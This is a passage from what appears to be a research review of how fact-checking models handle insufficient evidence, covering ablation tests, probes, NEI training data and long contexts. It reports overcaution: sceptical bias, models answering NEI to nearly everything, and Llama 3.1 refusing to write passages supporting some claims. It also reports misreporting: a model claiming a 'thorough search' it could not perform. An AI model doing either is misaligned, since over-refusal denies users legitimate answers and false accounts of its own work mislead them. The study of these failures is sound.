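|---|---:|
| All three still found the evidence sufficient | 430 |
| They disagreed | 823 |
| All three found it insufficient | 972 |

When all three classifiers found the evidence insufficient, they were almost always right, but when all three kept their verdict, they often no longer had the detail that justified it. The groups are equal in size by design, so the table doesn't show how common either error is overall. HoVer also combines "refuted" and NEI into one label, "not supported", which makes a change of verdict on its claims harder to interpret.

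On HoVer, the classifiers had the most trouble when a whole sentence was deleted from the evidence. People judged the remaining evidence insufficient in 156 of the 200 cases where the classifiers agreed it was sufficient, compared with 55 of 200 when a phrase was deleted. Some classifiers relied partly on the claim alone. Given only the claims from the HoVer test cases, BERT still classified 36% of them as having enough information, RoBERTa 23% and ALBERT 14%. The rates for FEVER and VitaminC were below 4%.

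ALBERT was the best of the three models at detecting missing information and the worst at recognising evidence that was still sufficient, while BERT was the reverse. Some of ALBERT's apparent skill may therefore come from a stronger tendency to answer NEI.

Atanasova and colleagues also paired each claim with the evidence for a different claim, chosen because it shared the most words with the claim being tested. The right answer was then always NEI, and the classifiers gave it 82% to 85% of the time on FEVER and 70% to 81% on VitaminC. This test can't identify a verifier that answers NEI by default, but it shows that shared words alone did not usually produce a decisive verdict.

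Recognising unrelated evidence was partly separate from recognising that a detail is missing. Atanasova and colleagues retrained the classifiers with extra examples made by deleting evidence. On VitaminC, this raised ALBERT's macro-F1 on the deletion test from 67 to 75 but lowered its accuracy on unrelated evidence from 81% to 76%. This is a further reason not to use a verifier's handling of unrelated passages to infer how it handles passages that undermine the claim.

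*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly removes the evidence a language model selected to justify its verdict. On FEVER, Llama 3 8B sometimes kept the same verdict after losing that evidence. Such a verdict may have come from the model's parametric knowledge or from the remaining passages.

Deletion tests work best on decisive verdicts. If a verifier has already answered NEI, removing more evidence will seldom change its answer, whether or not it detected the mismatch. To learn why it answered NEI, researchers have to swap or add evidence.

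### Swapping or adding evidence

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, used matched counterfactuals, which keep a FEVER claim the same but swap its evidence so that the correct label changes. A verifier that judges by the claim's wording should keep the old label after the swap. They trained a small classifier on GPT-2's internal states over the evidence text, rather than using the model's written verdict. After a swap, the classifier gave the new evidence's label about 46% of the time, the old label about 23%, and neither in the remaining 31%.

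The classifier thus responded to the evidence, but not reliably. A version that could also read the states over the claim had higher ordinary accuracy (84% against 44%), and Ananthula and Kumarappan suspect that it relied on the claim's wording. That explanation doesn't fit a second model, which they trained from scratch. Its full-text classifier followed swapped evidence 97% of the time, which it couldn't have done from the claim alone, because the claim stayed the same. The states over the claim may already have contained information from the evidence that came before it. The input also included the label itself, which the classifier may have been able to read.

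Swapped evidence can be faulty too. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), GPT-4o helped write altered evidence for fact-checking claims, and three people audited 100 examples. By majority vote, only 88 clearly had the intended label. A model may be right to keep its verdict on any of the other 12.

For undermining passages, the most useful change would be an addition, like adding the dinner note or the sentence about tides to the Larkby survey. The same comparison for a misrepresented study is:

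effect of the gap = P(supported | basis + unrelated passage) − P(supported | basis + gap passage)

If a verifier answers "supported" 70% of the time with the unrelated passage and 30% with the gap, the effect is 40 percentage points. The added passages should be similar in length, because extra text might lower support by itself. The basis and the gap should also visibly come from the same study, so that the verifier has the link it lacked in the single-passage experiment.

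Another check is to change the claim. A passage stating that researchers used cell cultures should reduce support for "hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19" but not for "chloroquine reduced infection in laboratory cells". If support falls equally for both, the verifier is reacting to the passage in general and has not identified the gap. Glockner and colleagues use a similar design when they compare passages containing the basis alone with passages containing both, but the passages differ between the groups, so other differences between them could affect the verdicts.

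### Comparing the explanation with the label

A model that answers NEI may still explain exactly what is wrong with the claim, for example that the study used only cells and therefore can't show a cure in people. In that case, it is hard to argue that the model missed the mismatch. If the explanation is only "the study does not mention this", the model may or may not have missed it.

Ghafoor and colleagues' method could show whether a model that answered NEI had noticed the mismatch. They use GPT-5 to break the model's explanation into the study's context, its findings, the premises that expose a mismatch and the type of fallacy. They then compare each line of reasoning with HealthFeedback's review. If one doesn't match, they check whether the study supports it, and three language models judge whether it is relevant and sufficient to justify an "incorrect" verdict.

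Only 19% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning matched the fact-checkers', but 82% passed either the comparison or the later checks. For Claude Opus 4.7, 12% matched and 87% passed, and for Qwen3-32B, 10% matched and 80% passed. These models were therefore usually giving specific reasons for rejecting a claim. But one author did the human checking and knew which model had written each explanation. The lack of true claims is also a limitation, since a model might produce equally plausible objections to a correct claim.

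Ghafoor and colleagues left out explanations for NEI verdicts. A similar analysis of these explanations could count how often they identify the actual gap between the claim and the evidence. It would work best on claims and studies the model could not have seen, since the model may already know the fact-checkers' objections to older ones.

Software engineering offers a simpler check. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check whether a reviewer's written reasons agree with its yes-or-no verdict. GPT-4o answers "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear", without judging whether the code is correct. For a fact-checker, the same check would separate NEI verdicts that match their explanations from those whose explanations support "refuted".

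Researchers can also interrupt reasoning models before they finish. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), models often indicated during their reasoning that a question had no answer, but made too little use of this in their final response. This is the opposite error from excessive NEI, but it shows that a final label can fail to reflect what a model worked out during its reasoning.

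A model can write a sensible explanation for a verdict it reached in some other way, so an explanation that names the gap shows that the model can identify it, but not that the gap determined the verdict. The addition test checks directly whether it did.

### Reading internal states

Each layer of a language model represents text as lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some property of the text from these numbers. If a probe can distinguish undermining passages from irrelevant ones, the model may represent a difference that does not appear in its NEI verdicts.

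Several recent studies have found gaps of this kind between hidden states and answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested eight models on 80 problems whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. It reports that a probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did 30 to 36 points worse, so the probe's accuracy was not just due to memorising its data.

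Two other studies are closer to the choice between NEI and a verdict. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested question answering from retrieved text and found that models answered between 40% and 99% of questions whose evidence was insufficient, and refused up to 30% of those with sufficient evidence. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on a single layer in each of 16 models to classify retrieved evidence as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. The probes reached up to 91% accuracy, and using them to decide when to answer cut false answers by up to 75% compared with the best prompt. The study attributes prompting's failures mostly to the models' behavioural biases, which fits the distinction between ability and inclination.

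A probe may score well by detecting something other than what it was designed to find. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials when asked whether a conclusion was valid, though half were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random valid case above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A probe still reached 0.82 with the premises removed and 0.83 with premises from another problem. Much of the signal therefore reflected how plausible the conclusion looked, and only the rest depended on the actual premises.

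Wording can produce an even more misleading result. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether 22 models register the strength of the evidence behind a clinical claim. When asked to choose among four grades, the models were right about 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while probes of their hidden states were right about 47% of the time. The probes' higher accuracy may reflect wording rather than hidden knowledge, because a program that only counted words and word fragments did better than the probes, with an AUC of 0.79 against a median of 0.72. Adding the hidden states to the word counts improved the result for none of the 22 models. When Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two grading schemes and tested them on a third, their AUC fell to 0.52.

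A probe trained on MissciPlus could have the same problem. Passages that expose gaps probably mention methods, samples and limitations more often than other passages, so the probe could recognise them by vocabulary without detecting any conflict with the claim. Researchers should therefore check that it beats a word-counting program, does worse when they remove or replace the claim, and works on studies outside its training data. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports a probe that detected unsupported text in news summaries with an F1 of 0.98, but the best result for the same model on invented contradictions was 0.70.

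Memory could also confound a probe's results. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that false answers based on familiar associations can produce nearly the same internal patterns as correct recall. A probe on a well-known health claim might therefore detect that the model recalls something about the subject, rather than that the study doesn't support the claim.

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present. The strongest warning comes from an experiment on computer code by Ananthula and Kumarappan. Classifiers recovered facts about a program from the model's hidden states with about 99% accuracy, but the model's written explanations described unrelated programs. For example, it explained a sorting program as one that adds up a list. The training data deliberately included mismatched explanations, so these errors are unsurprising,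 but they show that a model can carry accurate information without expressing it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by copying hidden states from one input into the processing of another, a method called activation patching. In a simple artificial task, Ananthula and Kumarappan found that patching an early layer changed the model's claim in 73% to 89% of cases after special training, compared with 31% without that training. Researchers could test a fact-checker in a similar way, by patching in the states from a passage that exposes a gap and checking whether support for the claim falls.

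### What different results would show

When a model answers NEI on a passage that exposes a gap, the table gives the most reasonable interpretation of that verdict after a further test.

| Result of the further test | What it would show about the NEI |
|---|---|
| Next to the claim's basis, the gap passage reduces support more than an unrelated passage does | The model can use the gap, and its NEI on the passage alone is no sign of a miss |
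| The gap passage has no extra effect, and a well-controlled probe finds no trace of it | The model probably missed the gap |
| The gap passage has no extra effect, but a well-controlled probe detects it | The information is present, but the verdict does not use it |
| The explanation identifies the gap, and the model rarely finds such faults in true claims | The model can identify the gap, and the label may simply not express it |
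| The explanation alleges a gap, but the model does so equally often for true claims | The model is generally suspicious |
| The model still answers NEI after researchers swap in sufficient evidence | The model may be answering NEI by default |

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may exist in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. A model may also identify gaps reliably and still require so much evidence that it answers NEI when the evidence is sufficient. Testing it on supported claims as well as misrepresented ones would reveal both behaviours.

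## How training examples and surrounding text shape the NEI verdict

A verifier may answer NEI too often or too rarely because of the NEI examples it was trained on. Annotators mark the sentences that settle a supported or refuted claim, but an NEI claim has none, so dataset builders have to put other text in the evidence field. The verifier may then learn to answer NEI whenever it sees similar text, even if it settles the claim.

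### FEVER's two kinds of filler

Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of filling the gap in 2018. One took a sentence from the Wikipedia page that their search program ranked closest to the claim, and the other took a sentence at random from anywhere in Wikipedia. They trained the same classifier on each version:

| Source of the NEI sentences | Accuracy with annotators' evidence | Accuracy of full system, verdict only | Accuracy of full system, verdict and evidence |
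|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest page | 80.8% | 52.1% | 32.6% |
| Random sentence | 88.0% | 50.4% | 23.5% |

Training on random sentences appeared to work better when the system didn't have to search for evidence. The NEI claims in that test also needed filler sentences, and if these came from the same source as in training, the classifier only had to notice a change of subject. In the full system, the search program returned sentences about the right subject. The classifier trained on random sentences often mistook related but uninformative text for support or refutation, which lowered its NEI recall.

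The last column gives credit for a decisive verdict only if the system also found the right evidence. This requirement lowered the random version's score by 27 points and the nearest-page version's by 20, so the random version more often reached the right decisive verdict without the annotators' evidence. The classifier is older than BERT, and its scores are only of historical interest, but developers still have to choose between easy and realistic filler.

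### Deleting the evidence

A newer approach creates NEI examples by removing the evidence from claims that have it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* uses this in a training method called REAL. Each claim appears twice, once with all the sentences and its original label, and once without the evidence sentences and with the label NEI. A model can't tell which label is right from the claim's wording, which is the same in both examples. The sentences left in the NEI example are still about the claim's subject.

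Deleting a marked sentence can leave other evidence behind, because annotators usually stop once they have found enough. When Thorne and colleagues had experts search without a time limit, they found that ordinary annotators had marked only 72% of the usable sentences. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, most of them about films he had appeared in. Labelling the remaining text NEI would train a verifier in sceptical bias, answering NEI even when its evidence is sufficient. REAL therefore has three language models look for further evidence and also deletes the sentences that most of them pick. On four datasets, models trained this way depended more on the supplied evidence than models with standard fine-tuning.

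### Five kinds of insufficient evidence

The most thorough comparison of filler is NEI-CAP, a testing protocol that Qiu and colleagues published in May 2026. They built five versions of SciFact that have the same kinds of supported and refuted cases but pair the NEI claims with different text. Every test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI cases.

| Kind of NEI example | What the verifier reads | Average length in tokens |
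|---|---|---:|
| Placeholder | A fixed marker meaning "no evidence" | 2 |
| Position-biased | Text from a predictable place in a document that doesn't settle the claim | 22 |
| Random | Text that belongs to an unrelated claim | 182 |
| Near miss | Text that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it | 225 |
| Cited | Text from a paper cited for the claim, without the sentences that settle it | 211 |

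The lengths for position-biased, near-miss and cited text are calculated from averages for whole test sets. By the same calculation, the evidence for supported and refuted claims averages about 266 tokens (words or parts of words). A verifier could therefore recognise position-biased and near-miss text by length alone.

Near-miss and cited passages can happen to support or refute a claim, so two annotators checked 250 of them and found that 14 supported the claim and 13 refuted it. Without this check, about one NEI label in nine would have been wrong, and a verifier that correctly answered "supported" or "refuted" would have been marked wrong. The annotators classed 195 of the other 223 passages as hard NEI, and 54 of these were in the test set. They agreed on the basic label in 94% of cases, but on why the evidence fell short in only 55%, for instance whether it was a near miss or covered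 part of the claim.

### Perfect scores and zero recall

Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa on each version and on three mixtures. The second column below shows how well each verifier did on the kind of NEI cases it was trained on. The other columns show its verdicts on the 54 hard cases, where NEI is always the correct answer.

| NEI examples in training | NEI F1 on the same kind | NEI recall on hard cases | Judged supported | Judged refuted |
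|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 87% | 13% |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0.000 | 91% | 9% |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.216 | 57% | 21% |
| Near miss | 0.675 | 0.691 | 14% | 17% |
| Cited | 0.578 | 0.679 | 7% | 25% |
| Mixture of the first three | – | 0.178 | – | – |
| Mixture of near miss and cited | – | 0.770 | – | – |
| Balanced mixture of all five | – | 0.915 | – | – |

The verifiers that scored best on examples like those they were trained on did worst on the hard cases, where the evidence is related to the claim but insufficient. Choosing a verifier by its score on familiar examples would therefore select one that never recognises such evidence as insufficient.

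In placeholder training, real text appears only with the labels "supported" and "refuted", so the verifier learns to treat every real passage as decisive. On the hard cases, it gave NEI an average probability of 1.3%. Qiu and colleagues call this high-confidence misclassification, but the high confidence was only in ruling out NEI. The average probabilities for "supported" and "refuted" were 54% and 45%, and that small lead made "supported" the verdict in 87% of cases. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, also never answered NEI after placeholder training, but its verdicts split 57% to 43%, so the loss of NEI is a more general result than the lean towards "supported".

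A verifier trained on placeholders also failed on HoVer when Qiu and colleagues removed one of several facts needed to settle a claim. It labelled none of the incomplete cases NEI, and it gave "supported" a probability of 98% for the claim that Brett Herron's team plays in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. A verifier trained on incomplete cases labelled 76% of them NEI. Annotators did not check these cases, so a few may still contain enough evidence.

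Kumar's fine-tuned model, which learned NEI only from empty evidence fields, may have the same weakness.

Training on random text works better than training on a placeholder, but it mostly teaches the verifier to detect a change of subject, and real search results seldom change the subject completely. The balanced mixture did best, although DeBERTa may also have benefited from having more examples, since Qiu and colleagues made the mixtures by combining the single versions. Their experiment with a language model removes that doubt.

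### What fine-tuning did to a language model

Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024, without fine-tuning and then fine-tuned it in three ways. Each training set had 831 examples, with the same supported and refuted cases and the same 294 NEI claims. Only the text supplied with the NEI claims changed.

| NEI examples in fine-tuning | NEI F1, placeholders | NEI F1, near miss and cited | NEI recall, 54 hard cases | F1 for "refuted" | Pairs fully right |
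|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 | 54% |
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 | 13% |
| Near miss and cited | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 | 65% |
| All five | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 | 65% |

The last column comes from a separate test with pairs of passages, described below.

The model recognised 52 of the 54 hard cases before placeholder training and fewer than one on average afterwards. The balanced version avoided most of this loss, even though only 110 of its NEI examples were near-miss or cited passages.

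Judged by recall on hard cases alone, the untuned model would be the best of the four. But part of that recall came from answering NEI too often:

| | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference labels | 42.9% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Untuned Qwen | 45.4% | 9.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen after balanced fine-tuning | 43.0% | 22.7% | 34.3% |

These percentages are rough estimates from the published F1 scores and proportions. Untuned Qwen correctly labelled about 95% of the NEI cases, but it also answered NEI on about 19% of the decisive ones and correctly labelled only about 38% of the refuted claims. This is a sceptical bias, and much of the resulting error was on refuted claims. After balanced fine-tuning, the model correctly labelled about 90% of the NEI cases, answered NEI on about 5% of the decisive ones and correctly labelled about 80% of the refuted claims.

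The error rates are better evidence that the model improved than matching the reference proportions would be, since a program could give each verdict the right number of times and still assign them to the wrong claims. If fine-tuning had only raised the model's threshold for answering NEI, its false NEI rate would have fallen to about 10% at an NEI recall of 90%, according to the bell-curve model from signal detection theory. The actual rate was about 5%. The threshold did rise, but the model also got better at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence (its d′ rose from about 2.6 to 2.9).

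The scores for "refuted" also show both effects. The model gave that verdict more often and recognised about twice as many refuted claims, which raised F1 from 0.532 to 0.795. Precision fell from about 91% to 79%, but most of its "refuted" verdicts were still correct. Answering NEI less often would not by itself explain the gain in F1, because the model could have called those claims supported instead.

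The experiment covers one model and one fine-tuning method, so the result might not hold for newer or larger models. Still, developers who fine-tune a capable model on badly made NEI examples risk making it worse.

### The same claim with two passages

Qiu and colleagues also built 114 pairs of examples that share a claim but have different passages. One passage settles the claim, and annotators judged the other insufficient. To get a pair fully right, a verifier must give the correct decisive verdict on the first passage and NEI on the second, so it can't succeed by working from the claim's wording alone or by always answering NEI.

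Several verifiers that did well on the insufficient passages alone did poorly under this requirement. After training on random text, RoBERTa answered NEI on 96% of the insufficient passages but gave the right verdict on only 9% of the sufficient ones. After position-biased training, the figures were 100% and 1%. It very probably answered NEI to nearly everything, since otherwise it must have confused support with refutation on almost every sufficient passage. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, DeBERTa, after the same training, answered NEI to both the sufficient and the insufficient passage, and gave the correct verdict for the sufficient one a probability of 0.1%.

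DeBERTa trained on placeholders recognised none of the 54 hard cases, yet it answered NEI on 90% of the insufficient passages in the pairs. The difference is plausibly due to length, since passages in the pairs average 24 tokens, compared with 217 in the larger set from which the 54 cases come. The NEI evidence in its training data was only two tokens long, so the model may treat a single short sentence as a placeholder.

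The two passages in each pair may differ in length, style and specificity, and any of these could change the verdict, so the pairs can't isolate the effect of sufficiency. A simple program using only features such as length and shared words could distinguish the insufficient passages in the pairs from the near-miss and cited ones with 99.7% accuracy. Qiu and colleagues tried to compare passages of similar length and wording, but had too few to reach a conclusion. For DeBERTa, switching to the insufficient passage lowered the probability of the correct decisive verdict by only 2 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the training.

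### Long inputs and buried evidence

The text around the evidence can also change a trained model's verdict. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models claims with the right evidence, which they hid in text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and placed the evidence at eleven points from beginning to end.

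These are the results for three of the models on FEVEROUS, a dataset of Wikipedia claims. Where two figures appear, they are the best and worst accuracy across the four lengths.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at start | Evidence in middle | Evidence at end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
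| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.70 |

Accuracy generally fell as the input grew, and evidence in the middle helped least. In the worst case, Qwen2.5 did worse with the evidence than with no evidence. However, the two Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000, and the larger one had its lowest score in the table when the evidence was at the end.

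A model that fails to find the evidence in the surrounding text should answer NEI, but Bernardelle and colleagues allowed only "supports" and "refutes". Their experiment therefore shows that burying evidence causes errors, but not whether the same models would answer NEI if allowed. On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate, Qwen2.5's accuracy dropped from 0.75 with no evidence to between 0.33 and 0.44 when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through the text. Random guessing would get about half right, so the model was probably favouring one verdict heavily or giving replies that counted as neither.

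*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) allows NEI as a label. Its dataset has 1,738 usable claims from language models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Three annotators looked at about nine web pages per claim, and a decisive verdict from one annotator outweighed NEI from the other two. An NEI label therefore usually means that none of the three found decisive evidence.

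All six models scored a macro-F1 between 0.69 and 0.77 when they read only the passage that annotators had quoted. When they had to find that passage among excerpts from up to ten pages, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.770 to 0.700 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 from 0.753 to 0.705. Replacing the quotation with a longer extract from one page accounted for nearly all of GPT-5.1's loss and about three-quarters of Sonnet 5's, and adding other pages accounted for the rest. Part of the drop may have occurred because annotators quoted no passage for NEI cases, which could make those cases easier to recognise when every other claim comes with a quotation. Macro-F1 doesn't show whether the extra errors were wrong NEI verdicts or wrong decisive ones.

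### Related text and the answer around the claim

Search programs return related text more often than unrelated text. In *InteGround*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) added related distractors to evidence that fully supported a statement, then asked models whether the statement followed. Since it always did, every error was a failure to accept sufficient evidence. The distractors made the models slightly more sceptical. Across six language models and four datasets, they lowered acceptance in 17 of 24 comparisons, but the average change was only about 2 percentage points. The models had only two labels to choose from, so a rejection could mean either NEI or "refuted".

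Removing part of the evidence had a larger effect, and its direction depended on the material. GPT-4o accepted 66% of school science statements with incomplete evidence. On statements that combine facts from several paragraphs, it accepted only 16% of the incomplete cases but also rejected 52% of the complete ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models fill gaps from their own knowledge. However, some of the gaps hardly matter. For example, the evidence for a statement about summer sunlight includes a sentence saying that a hemisphere of the Earth is a kind of place, which few readers would need.

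Real search results can do more harm. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested biomedical classifiers on 1,752 health claims. The classifiers' average macro-F1 was 0.547 with the claim alone and 0.692 with the reference evidence, but only 0.386 with abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research. The abstracts helped with claims drawn from research papers but mostly hurt with news and public-health claims. The scores don't show how many errors were NEI answers, and some of those answers may have been sensible, because the labels describe the reference evidence and not the retrieved abstracts.

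The clearest evidence on the direction of the errors comes from tests in which Niwa and colleagues also showed models the question and the full answer from which each claim came. One answer included the false claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee, followed by the correct number to call. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to use the answer only for tasks such as resolving pronouns, and warned that agreement with it was not evidence.

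GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were only slightly affected, but the four smaller open models got much worse. One of them, LLM-jp-4, had labelled 54% of claims supported, which is close to the true share. When it was also shown the question and answer, it labelled 93% supported, even though it still had the passage that annotators had quoted. NEI claims make up 32% of the data, so even if the remaining 7% of its answers were all correct NEI verdicts, it wrongly labelled 78% of the NEI claims supported. A checker that reads each claim in its original setting, as a deployed system often would, can therefore treat the text it is supposed to check as reliable.

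Even the order of the labels in the prompt can affect the verdict. When Qiu and colleagues rearranged them, the share of cases given a particular verdict changed by up to 25 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. They had planned to fine-tune Llama as well, but dropped it because of this sensitivity.

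## Refusing, abstaining and answering NEI

A model can withhold a decisive verdict by answering NEI, abstaining or refusing. An NEI answer is a statement about the evidence, and it is false if the evidence settles the claim. Abstaining avoids the risk of an error and involves no statement about the claim or the evidence. Refusing means declining the task itself, often because of safety training. Many studies count these outputs together, although each is right in different circumstances. The table gives one example of each, two of them from Larkby, the invented town with the closed swimming pool.

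| What the verifier reads | Right output | Why the other two are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that most adults want the pool reopened, with a passage on the pool's history | NEI | The passage plainly doesn't mention opinions, so there is no doubt to justify abstaining, and the request is harmless |
| The same claim, with the referendum result in a language the verifier reads poorly | Abstention | The evidence settles the claim, so NEI is false, and the request is harmless |
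| The claim that a certain recipe produces a nerve agent, with a chemistry paper that settles it | Refusal | NEI is false, and abstaining would present a decision about safety as doubt about the answer |

Confusing refusals with NEI answers can lead developers to fix the wrong fault. Suppose a verifier answers NEI on 10 of 100 decisive cases and refuses another 20. A program that records every missing verdict as NEI will report a false NEI rate of 30%. Developers might then lower the amount of evidence the verifier needs for a decisive verdict, which would not fix the refusals. Glockner and colleagues avoided this problem on MissciPlus by reporting missing verdicts separately from NEI.

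### When abstaining is worth the cost

Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs a. If the verifier's most likely verdict is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The verifier should therefore answer only when

1 − p < a, which means p > 1 − a

If the penalty for abstaining is low, say a = 0.2 because a person can quickly check the claim instead, the verifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. If a = 0.5, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A verifier that is 70% sure has an expected penalty of 0.3 for answering, so it should abstain at a = 0.2 but answer at a = 0.5.

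If a wrong verdict has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of a, the model should abstain only when its most likely verdict has a probability below 1 − a. When "supported" and "refuted" are the only possibilities, one of them always has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining can't reduce the expected penalty once a reaches 0.5. With NEI as a third possibility, the most likely verdict may have a probability of only a third, so abstaining can still reduce the expected penalty when a is slightly above 0.5.

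As a third verdict, NEI also needs its own penalty for being wrong, b. If n is the probability that NEI is the correct label, answering NEI has an expected penalty of b(1 − n). If b is 0, a verifier that minimises its expected penalty can answer NEI to every claim. If b is above 0 but no higher than a, the penalty for abstaining, then answering NEI never has a higher expected penalty than abstaining, even when the verifier is certain that the evidence settles the claim.

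Take a verifier that gives "supported" a probability of 60%, "refuted" 10% and NEI 30%. These are its expected costs:

| Cost of abstaining (a) | Cost of a wrong NEI (b) | "Supported" | NEI | Abstaining | Cheapest output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | NEI |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.20 | NEI |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Abstaining |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | "Supported" |

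At b = 0.25, the verifier answers NEI although it assigns support twice the probability of NEI. A low penalty for wrong NEI verdicts can therefore cause a sceptical bias even if the verifier assesses its evidence accurately.

### Llama 3.1 with and without evidence

The same model can lean towards NEI or away from it depending on whether it has evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set. In one experiment, the model had only its parametric knowledge. It wrote three questions about each claim, answered them, and then gave a justification and a verdict.

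They compared these verdicts with those of HerO, a fact-checking system built from open models, which they ran with 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. HerO first has the model write hypothetical fact-checking passages about the claim, then uses those passages to search for real evidence. It turns the results into questions and answers and gives a verdict. The last column below is calculated from the published rates of agreement.

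| Verdict | Without evidence | With retrieved evidence | Same verdict both times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported | 99 | 142 | 38 |
| Refuted | 133 | 334 | 108 |
| NEI | 235 | 12 | 8 |
| Conflicting | 33 | 12 | 2 |

HerO gave a different verdict on 227 of the 235 claims that the model labelled NEI without seeing evidence. The agreement on refuted claims is less impressive because HerO answered "refuted" on two-thirds of all claims. It also rejected at least 47 of the 99 claims that the model had labelled "supported" from memory.

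Without evidence, the model was prompted to use its own knowledge, and a small model probably lacks the knowledge to judge many of these claims. Its 235 NEI verdicts may therefore not all reflect what Bakke and Heggelund call a cautious bias, and comparing them with HerO's verdicts can't show how many were unnecessary. HerO's 12 NEI verdicts, by contrast, look like too few, because they make up 2.4% of the claims, while annotators gave that label to 6.2% of AVeriTeC's test set.

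One of the 235 is an example of an NEI verdict whose stated basis is false. The claim is that the actor Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs to refuse a part in an Apple commercial. According to the model's output, it had found no credible source "after conducting a thorough search", but it had no means of searching. The justification suggested that the claim might be a rumour or false, and the verdict was NEI, although "I don't know" would have been an honest answer.

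Other models abstain less often. Bakke and Heggelund cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT-3.5, also given no evidence, withheld a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims.

### Refusing to write one side

In a second experiment, Bakke and Heggelund changed the passages that HerO uses for its search. They asked Llama to write passages supporting each claim, refuting it or presenting both sides, and ran the rest of the system separately for each version. Llama argued both sides of the harmless claim about Connery, but refused to write supporting passages for some other claims, such as the claim that 5G causes COVID-19.

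The model gave at least one such reply for 94 of the 500 claims when it had to write in support, compared with 2 when it had to refute and 5 under HerO's usual prompt. Bakke and Heggelund found these replies by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I am unable to", so the 94 probably include some abstentions. In one of their examples, the model replied that it was "unable to verify" a claim about leaked documents from the Trump administration. That may be an honest statement of ignorance, whereas its reply about 5G was clearly a refusal.

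Changing the passages changed which documents the search found. On average, 42% of the documents found with either the supporting or the refuting passages were found with both. For the refuting and balanced passages, the figure was 56%. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half the documents as unique to one version, but if the two sets are the same size, these figures mean that between 28% and 41% of each set was missing from the other.

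The verdicts changed much less. Asking for supporting passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 percentage points and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount. The other versions changed no label's share by more than 0.8 points. Verdicts on individual claims could still change considerably. For a claim about a US politician and hospice fraud, HerO's usual prompt led to NEI, the refuting and balanced versions led to the correct verdict, "refuted", and the supporting version led to "conflicting".

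Bakke and Heggelund worry that one-sided refusals bias the system against controversial claims. The risk is small under HerO's usual prompt, which seldom led to refusals. It could be greater in a system where one model argues for a claim and another argues against it, like the multi-role procedure of Pavlíček and colleagues. If the model refuses to argue in favour, the judge may take the missing argument as a sign that the claim has no support. The experiment covers only one small model, and newer or larger ones may refuse less often or on different subjects.

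### Irrelevant text can make a model answer or abstain

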